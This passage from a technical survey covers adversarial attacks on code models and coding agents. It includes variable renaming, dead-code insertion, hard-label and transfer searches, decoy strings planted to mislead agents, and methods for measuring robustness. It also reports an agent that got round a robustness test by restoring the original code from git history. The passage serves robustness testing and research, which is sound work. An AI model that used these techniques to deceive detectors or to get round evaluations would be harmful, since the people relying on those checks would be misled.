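Quiring and colleagues also tried imitation without any access to the target model's answers. They trained a substitute random forest on separate files by the same programmers and ran the search against it. The search collected several successful programs rather than stopping at the first, and they tried the highest-scoring one on the target. Of the programs that fooled the substitute, 79% also fooled the target. The overall success rate was 52%, which implies that the search fooled the substitute in about two-thirds of attempts. The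 substitute closely matched the target because both used the same method and programmers, so an attacker who knows less should expect a lower rate.

The attack leaves indentation and other layout alone because any formatting tool can change them. A model trained only on layout identified 27.5% of programmers, but just 4.5% after a standard tool reformatted the code.

To test whether people would notice the edits, 15 students and professionals judged six files each and were right 60% of the time. They first saw three untouched files for comparison and knew that the attack had altered three of the six. Because there were few readers and their results differed widely, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 72%, which is compatible with either guessing or a modest ability to spot the changes. Several readers wrongly suspected untouched files because of unused type names or inconsistent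 style. The test did not examine whether a colleague who knew the author's habits would notice the edits.

The experiments are strong evidence that short sequences of ordinary edits can defeat these two models. They are weaker evidence for tree search itself, because Quiring and colleagues did not run a greedy or random search with the same edits and number of queries. *AdVulCode* (2023) later applied the method to vulnerability detectors, which it attacks with a modified tree search.

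### Learned attackers in 2025 and 2026

Attacks that learn a policy are still uncommon for source code. The 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues lists thirteen attacks that use a model's scores, and it categorises only two of them as learning a search policy. More recent examples come mainly from neighbouring fields.

*Cross-site scripting adversarial attacks based on deep reinforcement learning* (2025) re-examines attacks on detectors of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a malicious script into a web page. The agent's actions are rules for altering the script, much like CloneGen's operators. In one attack it discusses, from 2022, nearly all of the scripts reportedly escaped detection.

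Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained a policy to attack models that classify ordinary text. The models decide whether one sentence follows from another. The policy is a language model with 109.5 million parameters, of which Chen and colleagues trained only about 0.6 million. Its reward combines the fall in the target's confidence with the similarity of the new text to the old:

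reward = α × fall in confidence + (1 − α) × similarity

The attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about 2% or lower within 20 queries per text. This excludes the queries used in training, which Chen and colleagues consider a minor concern because they trained against models that needed little compute and ran on their own machines. They also tried three versions of the confidence reward, and none was consistently best.

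The method would need changes before it could attack code. In one successful attack, it replaced a full stop with the letter "g", which turned "people." into "peopleg". An edit like that would usually stop a program from compiling. The trained policy only generates replacement words, while a greedy search ranks the positions and tests the replacements. An attack on code could keep this structure, with a policy that generates new names.

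Newer attacks on code have tended not to train a policy. *XOXO* (2025), an attack on AI coding assistants, assumes that edits which each lower a model's confidence will lower it further when combined. Its greedy search therefore looks for edits that help and combines them. This takes much less computation than learning a policy, and the order of the edits hardly matters if the assumption holds. But the search could overlook the loop edit in the earlier example, which helps only in combination with another. A tester can try single edits on a small sample of programs first. If many of the edits lower the probability of the correct label, a greedy search is probably enough.

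Language models can also choose the edits. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) uses AI agents to extract rewriting patterns from existing code and apply them to other programs, as a defence that makes code harder for hostile agents to analyse. The paper reports that the analysing agents were surprisingly easy to confuse, and that they had more trouble identifying and undoing these rewrites than fixed ones such as loop unrolling. The evidence that the programs still behave the same comes only from tests. An agent that starts with broad knowledge of code doesn't need thousands of episodes to learn which edits are plausible, but it may still need many queries to learn which ones fool a particular model.

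### When training a policy pays

Training is a fixed cost, so it makes sense only if the tester can spread it over many programs. Suppose training takes T queries, an ordinary search takes q queries per program, and the trained policy takes k. Training saves queries when the number of programs N satisfies

N > T / (q − k)

If training a policy takes 300,000 queries and reduces the queries needed per program from 600 to 100, the trained policy uses fewer queries in total than ordinary search only when the test covers more than 600 programs. For 200 programs, ordinary search would need 120,000 queries and the trained policy 320,000, including training.

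This assumes that the two methods succeed equally often. The tester should check that assumption on programs not used in training, because a policy may do well on its training programs and poorly on others.

The target model must also stay the same long enough for training a policy to be worthwhile. If its owner updates it every month and the tester attacks only 200 programs per version, training a new policy each time will take more effort than it saves. An old policy may still work on a new version, but the mixed results for ASTNN and TBCCD show that success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another. Running the old policy on a few dozen programs would show whether it needs retraining.

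Training therefore best suits large, repeated tests of a model that the tester can query cheaply, such as one running on the tester's own computers. For a few programs, or a model that changes often, tree search is better if single edits have no effect, and greedy or beam search is better if they do.

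## Testing models that return only an answer, including large language models

Most of the searches described so far use the probability that the target model assigns to the correct label, which many services do not return. A hosted vulnerability detector may return only "safe" or "vulnerable", and a language model may return a summary or a patch.

Finding a version that fools the model takes more queries when the model returns only an answer. For the list-adding function with 27 versions, beam search found the one that fooled the model in seven queries, because better names lowered the reported probability. With answers only, every other version gets the same label as the original, so a failed attempt doesn't help choose the next one. Trying the 26 renamed versions in random order would take 13.5 queries on average. The gap is much wider for larger programs. A program with five variables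 and 30 candidate names for each has 31⁵ versions, about 29 million. If one in 10,000 fools the model, a random search needs about 10,000 queries.

Researchers who attack image classifiers call this the hard-label setting. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) explains that a small change to the input usually leaves the label unchanged, so an attacker can't estimate a gradient by comparing outputs.

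One way round this is to start with a large change and shrink it. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes such an attack on ordinary text. The attack starts from a text that the model already gets wrong, moves it back towards the original, and then searches for the most similar text that the model still gets wrong. The same idea works for code. A tester can apply twelve edits at once and, if the answer changes, undo them one at a time, restoring any edit whose removal brings back the correct answer. This takes twelve more queries, each showing whether the answer stays wrong without that edit. The method fails if the heavily edited program doesn't change the model's answer. Each intermediate program also needs a validity check, because an original name may clash with a new one.

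### Estimating a score from repeated answers

Language models usually pick their words at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute, so the same question can get different answers. A tester can use this to estimate the missing score by asking n times and counting the correct answers. If the true share of correct answers is q, the estimate has a typical error of

√( q(1 − q) / n )

With q = 0.9 and 20 answers, this is about 0.07, so 20 answers would often miss a rewrite that lowers q from 0.9 to 0.8. To detect that change four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, the tester needs about 200 answers for each version. Comparing 30 names for one variable would then take 6,000 queries, whereas a score-based search needs 30. Ten answers will usually reveal a larger fall, such as from 0.9 to 0.3. It therefore makes sense to try many rewrites a few times each and use the remaining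 queries on the most promising.

Repeated sampling gives almost no information at temperature 0, because nearly all the answers are the same. If the output is a patch, the tester can instead count how many of the project's tests the patch passes, which gives a partial score from a single answer.

### Searching on a substitute model

A tester can also run a score-based search on a different model that returns probabilities, then try the resulting programs on the target. This relies on transfer, so it works only to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

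Wen and colleagues measured transfer between CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on their four tasks. On average, 24% to 33% of the adversarial programs found on one model also fooled another, depending on the search and the kind of names. MHM's programs transferred most often, but MHM finds fewer adversarial programs. The programs that transferred made up 12% to 15% of all the programs the attacks started from, with little difference between methods.

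Anyone who repeats this experiment should first remove the programs that the second model gets wrong even when they are unaltered. The vulnerability detectors in the benchmark misclassified more than a third of unaltered functions, so if a program that fools one detector is also misclassified by another, the second detector may have been wrong about it before the attack.

Wen and colleagues also tried their programs on ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. For each method and each of the three source models, they sampled ten programs that had fooled the source model at authorship attribution. The average share that also fooled ChatGPT ranged from 7% for ALERT to 42% for the genetic algorithm with code-based names. They conclude that ChatGPT is not robust, but the trial is weak evidence for this. The small models had to name one of 66 programmers, whereas ChatGPT had to answer "True" or "False"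 to whether the same person wrote two pieces of code. In the published example, the two pieces are the same function with one parameter renamed. A model that guessed at random would be counted as fooled half the time. To show that the adversarial names caused the errors, the trial would need a comparison with pairs that differ by an ordinary new name. The sample size is also puzzling, because ten programs with one answer each can give only multiples of 10%, yet the published rates for single source models include 4% and 49%.

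Transfer was much stronger in an experiment on code search, in which a model ranks pieces of code by how well they match a request in ordinary language. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) renamed the identifiers in irrelevant code to make it look relevant. They chose the names using the gradients of CodeT5+, a small open model, and favoured names close to the words of the request. They then tested the renamed code on other models, including Voyage-code-3, a commercial model whose internals are secret. The renaming raised Voyage-code-3's similarity score for 99% of 10,000 pairs of requests and Python programs.

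On a sample of 1,000 pairs, Wang and colleagues compared their method with CodeAttack, which they had adapted to code search. CodeAttack queried Voyage-code-3 directly, making 10.8 million calls and raising the similarity by 0.05 on average. The transferred programs needed one call each and raised it by 0.28.

The programs also misled large language models. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro had to pick the candidate function that matched a description. When Wang and colleagues replaced two of the wrong candidates with renamed versions, accuracy fell by 14 to 22 percentage points across five programming languages. On C++, Gemini's accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. Unlike the small models, the large language models were much less affected when the new names ignored the original code's naming style. Gemini's accuracy on C++ was then 90%.

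The two studies' results probably differ because their attacks exploit different weaknesses. A name that makes CodeBERT misclassify a program may work only because of a quirk in CodeBERT, but all search models give higher scores to code containing words that resemble the request. Wang and colleagues' results support this explanation. When their attack no longer favoured such words, the average gain in similarity fell by a fifth on CodeT5+, the model they had used to choose the names, and by more than two-fifths on Nomic-embed-code, a larger model they attacked by transfer.

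### Edits chosen without asking the target

Some older attacks choose their edits using general knowledge about how models learn. In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2021) studied the method-naming model code2seq and found that frequent words in the training data tend to have longer embedding vectors, except for the most common words. Longer vectors have more influence on the prediction, so frequent words make disruptive variable names, and an attacker can find them using only word counts.

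STRATA picks one local variable at random and replaces its name with a frequent word repeated five times, such as `indexIndexIndexIndexIndex`. On the code2seq model with the most training data, this lowered the F1 score from 0.608 to 0.388. Repeating words drawn from the whole vocabulary lowered it only to 0.488, and using a frequent word once lowered it to 0.548, so both the choice of word and the repetition mattered.

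The attack doesn't query the target for each program, but it still involves some feedback. Springer and colleagues report results for the number of frequent words that worked best on each model, and a tester without scores would have to guess that number. The names are also obviously strange, and the experiments covered only code2seq.

Yang and colleagues' survey lists only one attack on code models that needs nothing but the target model's answer, DIP, which Na and colleagues published in 2023. DIP inserts dead code, guided by knowledge from another model, until the label changes. It leaves the original statements unchanged, so it avoids most of the risks of renaming and restructuring, but a tool that removes dead code could undo the attack.

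A more recent kind of dead code targets coding agents, language models that can search files, edit them and run commands. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (*A Jagged Frontier*, 2026) take words from a bug report and plant them in unused strings and methods. An agent that searches the project for those words finds the decoys along with the relevant code. The tester can prepare the decoys before the agent's first run.

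### Three causes of a changed answer

The simplest option is ordinary metamorphic testing with a fixed set of transformations, and most studies of large language models work this way. A changed answer can then have at least three causes:

- Sampling noise: the model might have given a different answer to the unchanged program too.
- Memorisation: the model saw the original program and its solution in training, and recalls the solution only when the text looks familiar.
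- Sensitivity to form: the model responds to names or layout that have no bearing on the correct answer, even in code it has never seen.

Noise is especially dangerous in a search. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time, whatever the variable names. A tester tries 30 rewrites, asks once about each and stops at the first wrong answer. The chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, so the search will nearly always report an adversarial program even though no rewrite has any effect. To prevent this, the tester should ask ten more times about the program the search found, and count it as adversarial only if at least five of the new answers are wrong. This model would give that many wrong answers by chance in only about one in 600 retests.

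### Predicting what a program returns

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 language models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions. Given a function and an input, the model has to return the output. One set of rewrites swapped operands or blocks, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, or added dead code. Another replaced all identifiers with names that were common in 50 Python projects but unrelated to the function. The researchers ran the rewritten functions to confirm that the outputs were the same. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models.

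| Model | Original | Structure changed | Names changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.9% | 45.7% | 47.0% |

Most of the 14 models were fairly robust. Eight showed no statistically significant change under the structural edits, and eight showed none under renaming. GPT-5.2 was the main exception, losing about 23 points with either type of edit.

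In another experiment in the same paper, Spiess and colleagues left the programs alone and changed the prompt, telling the model to keep track of types and to report an exception if the code would raise one. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original programs and inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, as large a drop as the rewrites had caused. This casts doubt on the explanation that the rewrites lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy because it is unusually sensitive to the form of code. Part of the loss with the new prompt came from false predictions of exceptions, in about 4% of cases, and the rest remains unexplained. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with the new prompt.

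Giving the unchanged functions new inputs also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy, to 79.6%. The model was almost perfect on the benchmark's own questions in their usual wording but scored between 76% and 80% after any of these changes, as one would expect if it had memorised many of the answers. Spiess and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 is more overfitted than GPT-5 Nano, which would also fit this explanation, but they did not test for memorisation directly.

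New inputs are a useful check for memorisation because the correct output usually changes with them, which makes a memorised answer wrong. They also show how consistently a model can follow one program. GPT-5.2 was right on all ten new inputs for 56% of the functions, GPT-5 Nano for 83% and Gemini 3 Pro for 97%.

### Repairing bugs that the model may have seen

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* compares an older and a newer collection of Java bugs. Researchers have used the older one, Defects4J, for years, so its 854 bugs are likely to have fixes in many models' training data. The newer one, GitBug-Java, has 199 bugs from January to October 2023. The team selected bugs whose fix lies within a single function and applied nine kinds of edit to the code, including replacing names with synonyms, replacing `for` loops with `while` loops, and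 swapping comparisons.

The team prompted each of seven models ten times with the original bug and ten times with the rewritten one. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the resulting patches passed all the project's tests. These are the average success rates on Defects4J, for bugs that the model had fixed at least once in their original form:

| Model | Bugs | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
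| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% |

Choosing the bugs in this way exaggerates the drop. If a model had a 5% chance per prompt of fixing each bug in a large collection, then with ten prompts per bug it would fix about 40% of the bugs at least once. Its average success rate on those bugs would be 12.5%, because the bugs it failed to fix in all ten attempts are left out. If it tried the same bugs again without any rewriting, its rate would return to 5%. This fall is almost as large as StarCoder2's. The distortion should be much smaller for Claude, which succeeded on most of its prompts. Some individual results are also far too extreme to be noise. For example, Claude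 fixed the bug Jsoup-15 in all ten attempts on the original and in none of the ten on the rewritten version.

On GitBug-Java, two of the three models tested did not get worse. Claude's rate went from 68.1% to 68.4% on 37 bugs, and GPT-4o's from 50.6% to 52.4% on 17. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 55.3% to 46.7% on 15 bugs, but the drop was not statistically significant. The contrast with Defects4J is consistent with the models having memorised Defects4J fixes, but these samples are tiny. Given the training dates in the paper, the models could also have seen some of the GitBug-Java fixes.

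The team looked for more direct evidence in the four open models using negative log-likelihood, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Each token contributes −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A low average suggests that the text, or something very like it, was in the model's training data. In all four models, the average drop after rewriting was largest for the most familiar fifth of the bugs. Among the more familiar half, the drop tended to be smaller for less familiar bugs, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.40, though the highest, for StarCoder2, was based on few bugs and was not significant.

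In three of the four models, the drop grew again for the least familiar bugs, where the models could hardly have relied on memory. Familiarity therefore can't explain all of the drop on Defects4J, and some of it is probably due to sensitivity to form. The method can't be used when a model returns only an answer, because it requires the probability of every token in the program.

### Hardware assertions at temperature 0

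In the study of hardware assertions, Aditi ran two models at temperature 0 to limit sampling noise. Besides renaming, Aditi tested two edits that seem even more trivial. One reversed the order of conditions, turning `a && b && c` into `c && b && a`, and the other added redundant parentheses. The reversal applied to 280 of the 295 assignments. In the table, "Lost" means the share of originally correct assertions that became wrong.

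| Edit | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accuracy | Lost | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite accuracy | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the conditions | 70.0% to 67.1% | 9.7% | 53.2% to 58.2% | 16.1% |
| Rename identifiers | 69.8% to 68.8% | 10.2% | 53.9% to 63.7% | 19.5% |
| Add parentheses | 69.8% to 58.6% | 21.8% | 53.9% to 49.8% | 27.0% |

Adding parentheses harmed both models most, although it only makes the existing grouping explicit. Aditi inspected 30 of the lost assertions by hand. In 28 the logic was wrong, for example because a condition was missing, and in two the model had broken the required format.

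Temperature 0 hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. If a model gives a correct continuation 51% probability and a wrong one 49%, it will choose the correct one every time. Almost any edit could reverse that choice, so a lost assertion may show only that the two probabilities were close. A tester can check for this with a placebo, an edit too slight to matter to any reader, such as a blank line or a reworded instruction. If the placebo changes nearly as many answers as the parentheses do, the parentheses themselves are not the problem. Aditi makes no claim about why the models failed.

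### Coding agents and the models of late 2026

Repeated runs matter most for agents, because an agent makes dozens of decisions per run and any of them may differ the next time. Mahmud and colleagues gave agents 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, in which the agent must fix a problem in a real software project. They tested four models, each with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. For every task, they ran the agent 20 times on the unchanged project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. Each version combined three of 14 kinds of edit at random places. The edits did not depend on the agent's behaviour, so the results are a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

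The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, but only six of the drops were clearly larger than the noise. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The scaffold mattered as much as the model. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B's success rate fell by 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.5 with the other.

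Even with 20 runs of each kind, a difference on a single task must be about 25 points or more to be distinguishable from noise. Of 432 single-task comparisons, 14 showed a difference that large, no more than one might expect by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence for an effect comes from the averages.

Agents can also bypass the test by recovering the original code from the project's history. One agent using MiniMax M2.5 saw that the latest commit had introduced the strange code and restored the earlier version. A tester should remove the original code from the history before starting.

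*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (October 2026) reports much larger effects on newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The agent receives a project with a known flaw and must construct an input that triggers it. Across six model-scaffold combinations and 21 kinds of natural edit, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%.

The researchers also tried six conventional edits on their main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in 63.3% of runs on the original code:

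| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reformat the code | 66.7% |
| Turn `if` chains into `switch` | 65.0% |
| Remove comments | 58.3% |
| Insert dead code | 53.3% |
| Turn loops into recursion | 31.6% |
| Rename identifiers | 23.3% |

Renaming, the oldest of these attacks, was still the most damaging. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain drops this large. The researchers ran the original and six of the most effective natural edits up to nine times per task, and the gap stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points however many runs they counted. But repeated runs do not make up for having few tasks, and the rates in the table are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 20 tasks with three runs each.

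Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the projects are public and were probably in the models' training data. The results for reformatting and `switch` statements are some evidence against it, since both edits change the text the models would have memorised and neither hurt performance.

### A test that separates the causes

The basic control is to ask again about the unchanged program. Suppose a tester takes 100 programs from a public benchmark and asks a model about each one once. It answers 80 correctly. The tester then asks two more questions about each of those 80, one with the original program and one with a rewritten version. To look for memorisation, the tester does the same with 100 new programs that nobody has published. These are the invented results:

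| | Public benchmark | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong when asked again, unchanged | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong when asked again, rewritten | 16 | 12 |
| Difference | 6 | 2 |

Of the 80 benchmark programs the model first answered correctly, it got 16 wrong after rewriting and 10 wrong when asked again about the unchanged programs. Subtracting this control lowers the failure rate attributed to rewriting from 20% to 7.5%, or 6 programs. The control also removes the distortion from choosing only programs the model got right at first, because that choice affects both later questions equally.

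On the new programs, which the model cannot have memorised, the difference is 2, or 2.5%. This is an estimate of sensitivity to form. Memorisation might explain the other 5 percentage points on the benchmark. This interpretation is fair only if the two sets are similar in length, difficulty and number of edits. If the benchmark programs had twice as many variables to rename, for instance, the difference might be larger for that reason alone.

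Differences of 6 and 2 programs could easily be chance, so a real test needs more programs or more answers for each, and should report confidence intervals. To judge one particular rewrite, the tester has to repeat that rewrite as well. Suppose 20 new answers to each version give these counts:

| Program | Correct, unchanged | Correct, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| B | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

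The rewrite of program A clearly makes the model answer wrongly most of the time. The result for program B is compatible with no effect. If the model had been asked only one question about each version, the rewrite of B would still have appeared to work in about a third of tests, because the chance of a correct answer on the original and a wrong one on the rewrite is 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%.

If the aim is to estimate the average effect of a kind of rewriting, it is better to spend each run on a new version. Mahmud and colleagues show why. Let R be the total number of runs on rewritten code and K the number of runs on each version. Let σ² be the variance in the success rate from one version to another, and ν the average noise within a version. The variance of the estimated success rate is then

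(Kσ² + ν) / R

For example, if R = 20, σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.12, the typical error is 9 percentage points with 20 versions run once each and 13 points with four versions run five times each.

The tester should also alternate between unchanged and rewritten programs instead of finishing one set before starting the other. The owner of a hosted model can update it without notice, and an update between the two sets would look like an effect of the rewriting.

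## Measuring robustness and judging a reported attack

Most papers on these attacks report the attack success rate, which measures how well the attack works. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs its robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs the model gets right both before and after the attack.

### From attack success to robust accuracy

Suppose a model labels K of N test programs correctly, and an attack finds adversarial programs for S of those K. Then

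clean accuracy = K / N

attack success rate = S / K

robust accuracy = (K − S) / N = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Zhang and colleagues attacked ASTNN with MHM. The model's clean accuracy was 98.2% and the attack's success rate was 92.1%, so the model's robust accuracy was 0.982 × 0.079, or about 7.8%. If the 1,000 attacked programs were typical, the model would get about 9,540 of the 9,718 test programs right before the attack and about 750 after it.

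Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank models differently. A model with 95% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 47.5%. A model with 60% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate has a lower robust accuracy, 42%, even though attacks on it succeed less often.

Other papers report the relative fall in a model's score, which is (a − r)/a when accuracy falls from a to r. This equals the attack success rate as long as the attack leaves alone the programs that the model already gets wrong. The two are not equal when the score is F1 or BLEU. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* reports a "success rate" of 70.3% against one Java summariser, but this is the relative fall in its average BLEU score, from 44.6 to 13.2, and not the share of summaries that became wrong.

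### Query cost

An average number of queries can mean at least three things. Suppose an attack on 100 programs succeeds on 60 after 100 queries each, and gives up on the other 40 after 1,000 queries each. It has used 46,000 queries in total:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over successful attacks only | 100 |
| Total queries / programs attacked | 460 |
| Total queries / adversarial programs found | 767 |

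Duan and colleagues divide by the number of programs attacked, which gives the easiest figure to use when planning a test. Averaging over only the successful attacks leaves out the effort spent on failed ones, so an attack that succeeds only on easy programs looks efficient.

*HogVul* (2026) presents an attack on vulnerability detectors and reports its success rate per query. This ratio can favour an attack that stops early. An attack that succeeds on 20% of programs with 10 queries each scores 2 percentage points per query, while one that succeeds on 60% with 100 queries each scores 0.6.

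Plotting the success rate against the number of queries is more informative than reporting it for one query budget. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) illustrates how much the budget can matter, although for a different kind of attack. GPT-5.4 wrote test inputs meant to expose security flaws in code it had also written. It succeeded on 20% of tasks with one attempt and 40% with 10 to 20 attempts. Weaker attacking models levelled off earlier, so a comparison at a single budget could understate the difference between attackers.

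### Extent of change and similarity

The simplest measures of change are counts. *XOXO* reports both the number of identifiers changed and the number of positions where they occur. Renaming `count` to `nil` in the "Shift only" program changes one identifier in four positions. A tester can also report the share of tokens changed:

extent of change = tokens changed / tokens in the original program

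Edit distance is less suitable for code. Turning `count` into `nil` takes five single-character edits, so renaming four occurrences has an edit distance of 20, even though the program works as before. Changing `<` to `<=` has an edit distance of 1 and can change the program's output. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* therefore sets no limit on distance and allows any rewrite that its behaviour-preserving rules can produce.

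Many papers also compare embeddings. If u and v are the vectors for the original and rewritten programs, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Duan and colleagues compute it with CodeBERT. On clone detection, the averages for five attacks are all between 94% and 98.4%, even though some attacks only rename variables and others also add or rearrange code. In one example, the similarity was 98.18% after Strike inserted new lines and 98.14% after ALERT's renaming, although a reader would immediately see that these are different kinds of edit.

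A high similarity score also doesn't mean that the edits look natural. If the embedding averages over all the tokens in a long program, one bizarre name hardly affects it, but a reader may notice the name immediately. Yang and colleagues criticised one such name, `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which had been given to a buffer. A score such as 97% is hard to interpret without knowing how two unrelated programs would score.

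### Why a failed attack proves little

A valid adversarial program shows that the model fails on that input. If an attack finds none, the model may be robust on that input, or the search may have stopped too early or tried the wrong names. Robust accuracy measured with any attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better search may lower the measured figure.

Suppose a model labels 100 programs correctly. Attack A succeeds on 60 of them, attack B succeeds on 50, and both succeed on 30. The robust accuracy is at most 40% based on attack A alone and at most 50% based on attack B alone. At least one attack succeeds on 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 programs, so the robust accuracy is at most 20%.

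The limit also depends on which rewrites the tester allows. An attack that only renames variables gives a valid upper limit for a test that allows renaming and loop rewrites, because every program it finds would also count in that test. An attack that uses both kinds of rewrite may not give a valid limit for a renaming-only test, since some of its successes may need a loop rewrite. Invalid programs can also make the limit too low, because they are wrongly counted as model failures.

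### How CARROT measures robustness

*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* built a measurement method on this reasoning. Its framework, CARROT, has separate parts for attacking, measuring and retraining models. For a model C and a program x, it defines

R(x) = 0 if some permitted rewrite changes the model's answer, and 1 otherwise

CARROT estimates R(x) by running a set of attacks, A:

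R_A(x) = 0 if any attack in A finds such a rewrite, and 1 otherwise

Averaging over the test programs gives the measured robustness, which can never be lower than the true robustness on those programs:

R ≤ R_A

The formula requires only that the model's answer stay the same, while the accompanying text requires it to stay accurate. If the model gets a program wrong from the start and keeps giving the same wrong answer, the result satisfies the formula but does not add to robust accuracy.

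CARROT's own set contains two attacks. The first is the white-box, gradient-guided renaming search that did more damage than MHM on average. The second inserts or deletes empty statements, branches that never run and loops that never start, and needs only the model's outputs. A black-box tester can measure robustness the same way with any attacks that do not need gradients.

The experiments compared this set with random search and with MHM. On functionality classification, CARROT's upper limits on robustness for three models were all below 2%. On average, they were more than 50 times lower than the limits from random search and 19 times lower than those from MHM. A tester who used only random search would have thought the same models far more robust.

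On clone detection, the limits stayed above 40%. The paper suggests that ASTNN may be more robust than two sequence models, partly because its limit was much higher than theirs on this task. But MHM beat CARROT's renaming attack against ASTNN on this task, so the high limit may be due as much to a weak search as to a robust model. Adding MHM to CARROT's set would have been a simple improvement, because the combined limit can't be higher than either separate limit.

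The paper also suggests that a model with a measured robustness close to 1 is very likely robust. This does not follow from the definition, since an attack that tried one harmless edit per program would also give a value close to 1.

### When the classifier is weak to begin with

Strike's highest success rates came from vulnerability detection on the Juliet data. Duan and colleagues report them separately for vulnerable and safe functions. The last column is calculated from their overall success rates.

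| Model | Clean accuracy | Vulnerable functions relabelled safe | Safe functions relabelled vulnerable | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 63.76% | 99.23% | 98.50% | 0.7% |
| CodeGPT | 65.23% | 99.15% | 98.45% | 0.8% |
| CodeT5 | 63.62% | 98.54% | 97.25% | 1.3% |

These detectors were not very good before the attack, since random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The attack could also change their answers almost every time in both directions, whereas a detector that was merely biased towards "safe" should be much easier to push towards that answer than away from it. These results suggest that the models' answers depended little on the flaws, or that many of their probabilities were close to one half. The success rates therefore reflect the weakness of the classifiers as much as the strength of the attack.

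A detector that labelled every function vulnerable would be useless, but the attack could not change its output. If half of the test functions were vulnerable, its robust accuracy would be 50%, far above that of the three trained models. Evaluations should therefore compare robust accuracy with the accuracy of a constant answer, as well as with clean accuracy.

A newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, had a similar clean accuracy of about 62%, and Strike succeeded on 99.96% of the functions the model had labelled correctly. On clone detection, where clean accuracy was 96% to 97%, Strike's average success rate was 35.5%. The tasks differ in other ways, so this does not prove that low accuracy made the vulnerability detectors easy to fool. Applying a few random edits to each function would help to find out, because if those also changed most of the answers, the models would fail even without a sophisticated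 attack.

### Correct summaries that score zero

As earlier studies did, Duan and colleagues treat a BLEU-4 score of zero as a successful attack on a summary. The score is calculated as

BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the fraction of the summary's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference summary, and b is a penalty for summaries shorter than the reference. If the two summaries share no four-word sequence, p₄ is zero and so is the score.

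*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* includes a Java method with this reference summary: "removes a member with the specified name from this object". Here are two invented summaries of the same method, with scores out of 100:

| Summary | Correct? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| deletes the entry that has the given name | Yes | 0 |
| adds a member with the specified name to this object | No | 58 |

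The criterion would count the correct summary as a successful attack and the false one as a failure. Duan and colleagues exclude summaries that scored zero before the attack, but this doesn't solve the problem. The models' average scores on unaltered code were only about 19 to 20, so many summaries probably shared few four-word sequences with the reference. Changing one or two words could remove all of those matches.

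The rewrite may also change what a good summary should contain. The same paper gives the example of a function called `avg_velocity`, which divides `distance` by `time`. Someone could rename these identifiers to `density`, `mass` and `volume`. A summary describing the renamed function as computing density would be reasonable, but it might share no four-word sequence with the old reference.

Some versions of BLEU add a small amount to the counts so that the score isn't zero when no four-word sequence matches. A paper that uses this criterion should therefore state which version it used. It should also report how many summaries human readers judged false in a sample of those counted as successful attacks.

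### How much could be chance?

A success rate measured on a sample of programs is only an estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show its uncertainty. For a success rate p measured on n programs, the 95% interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

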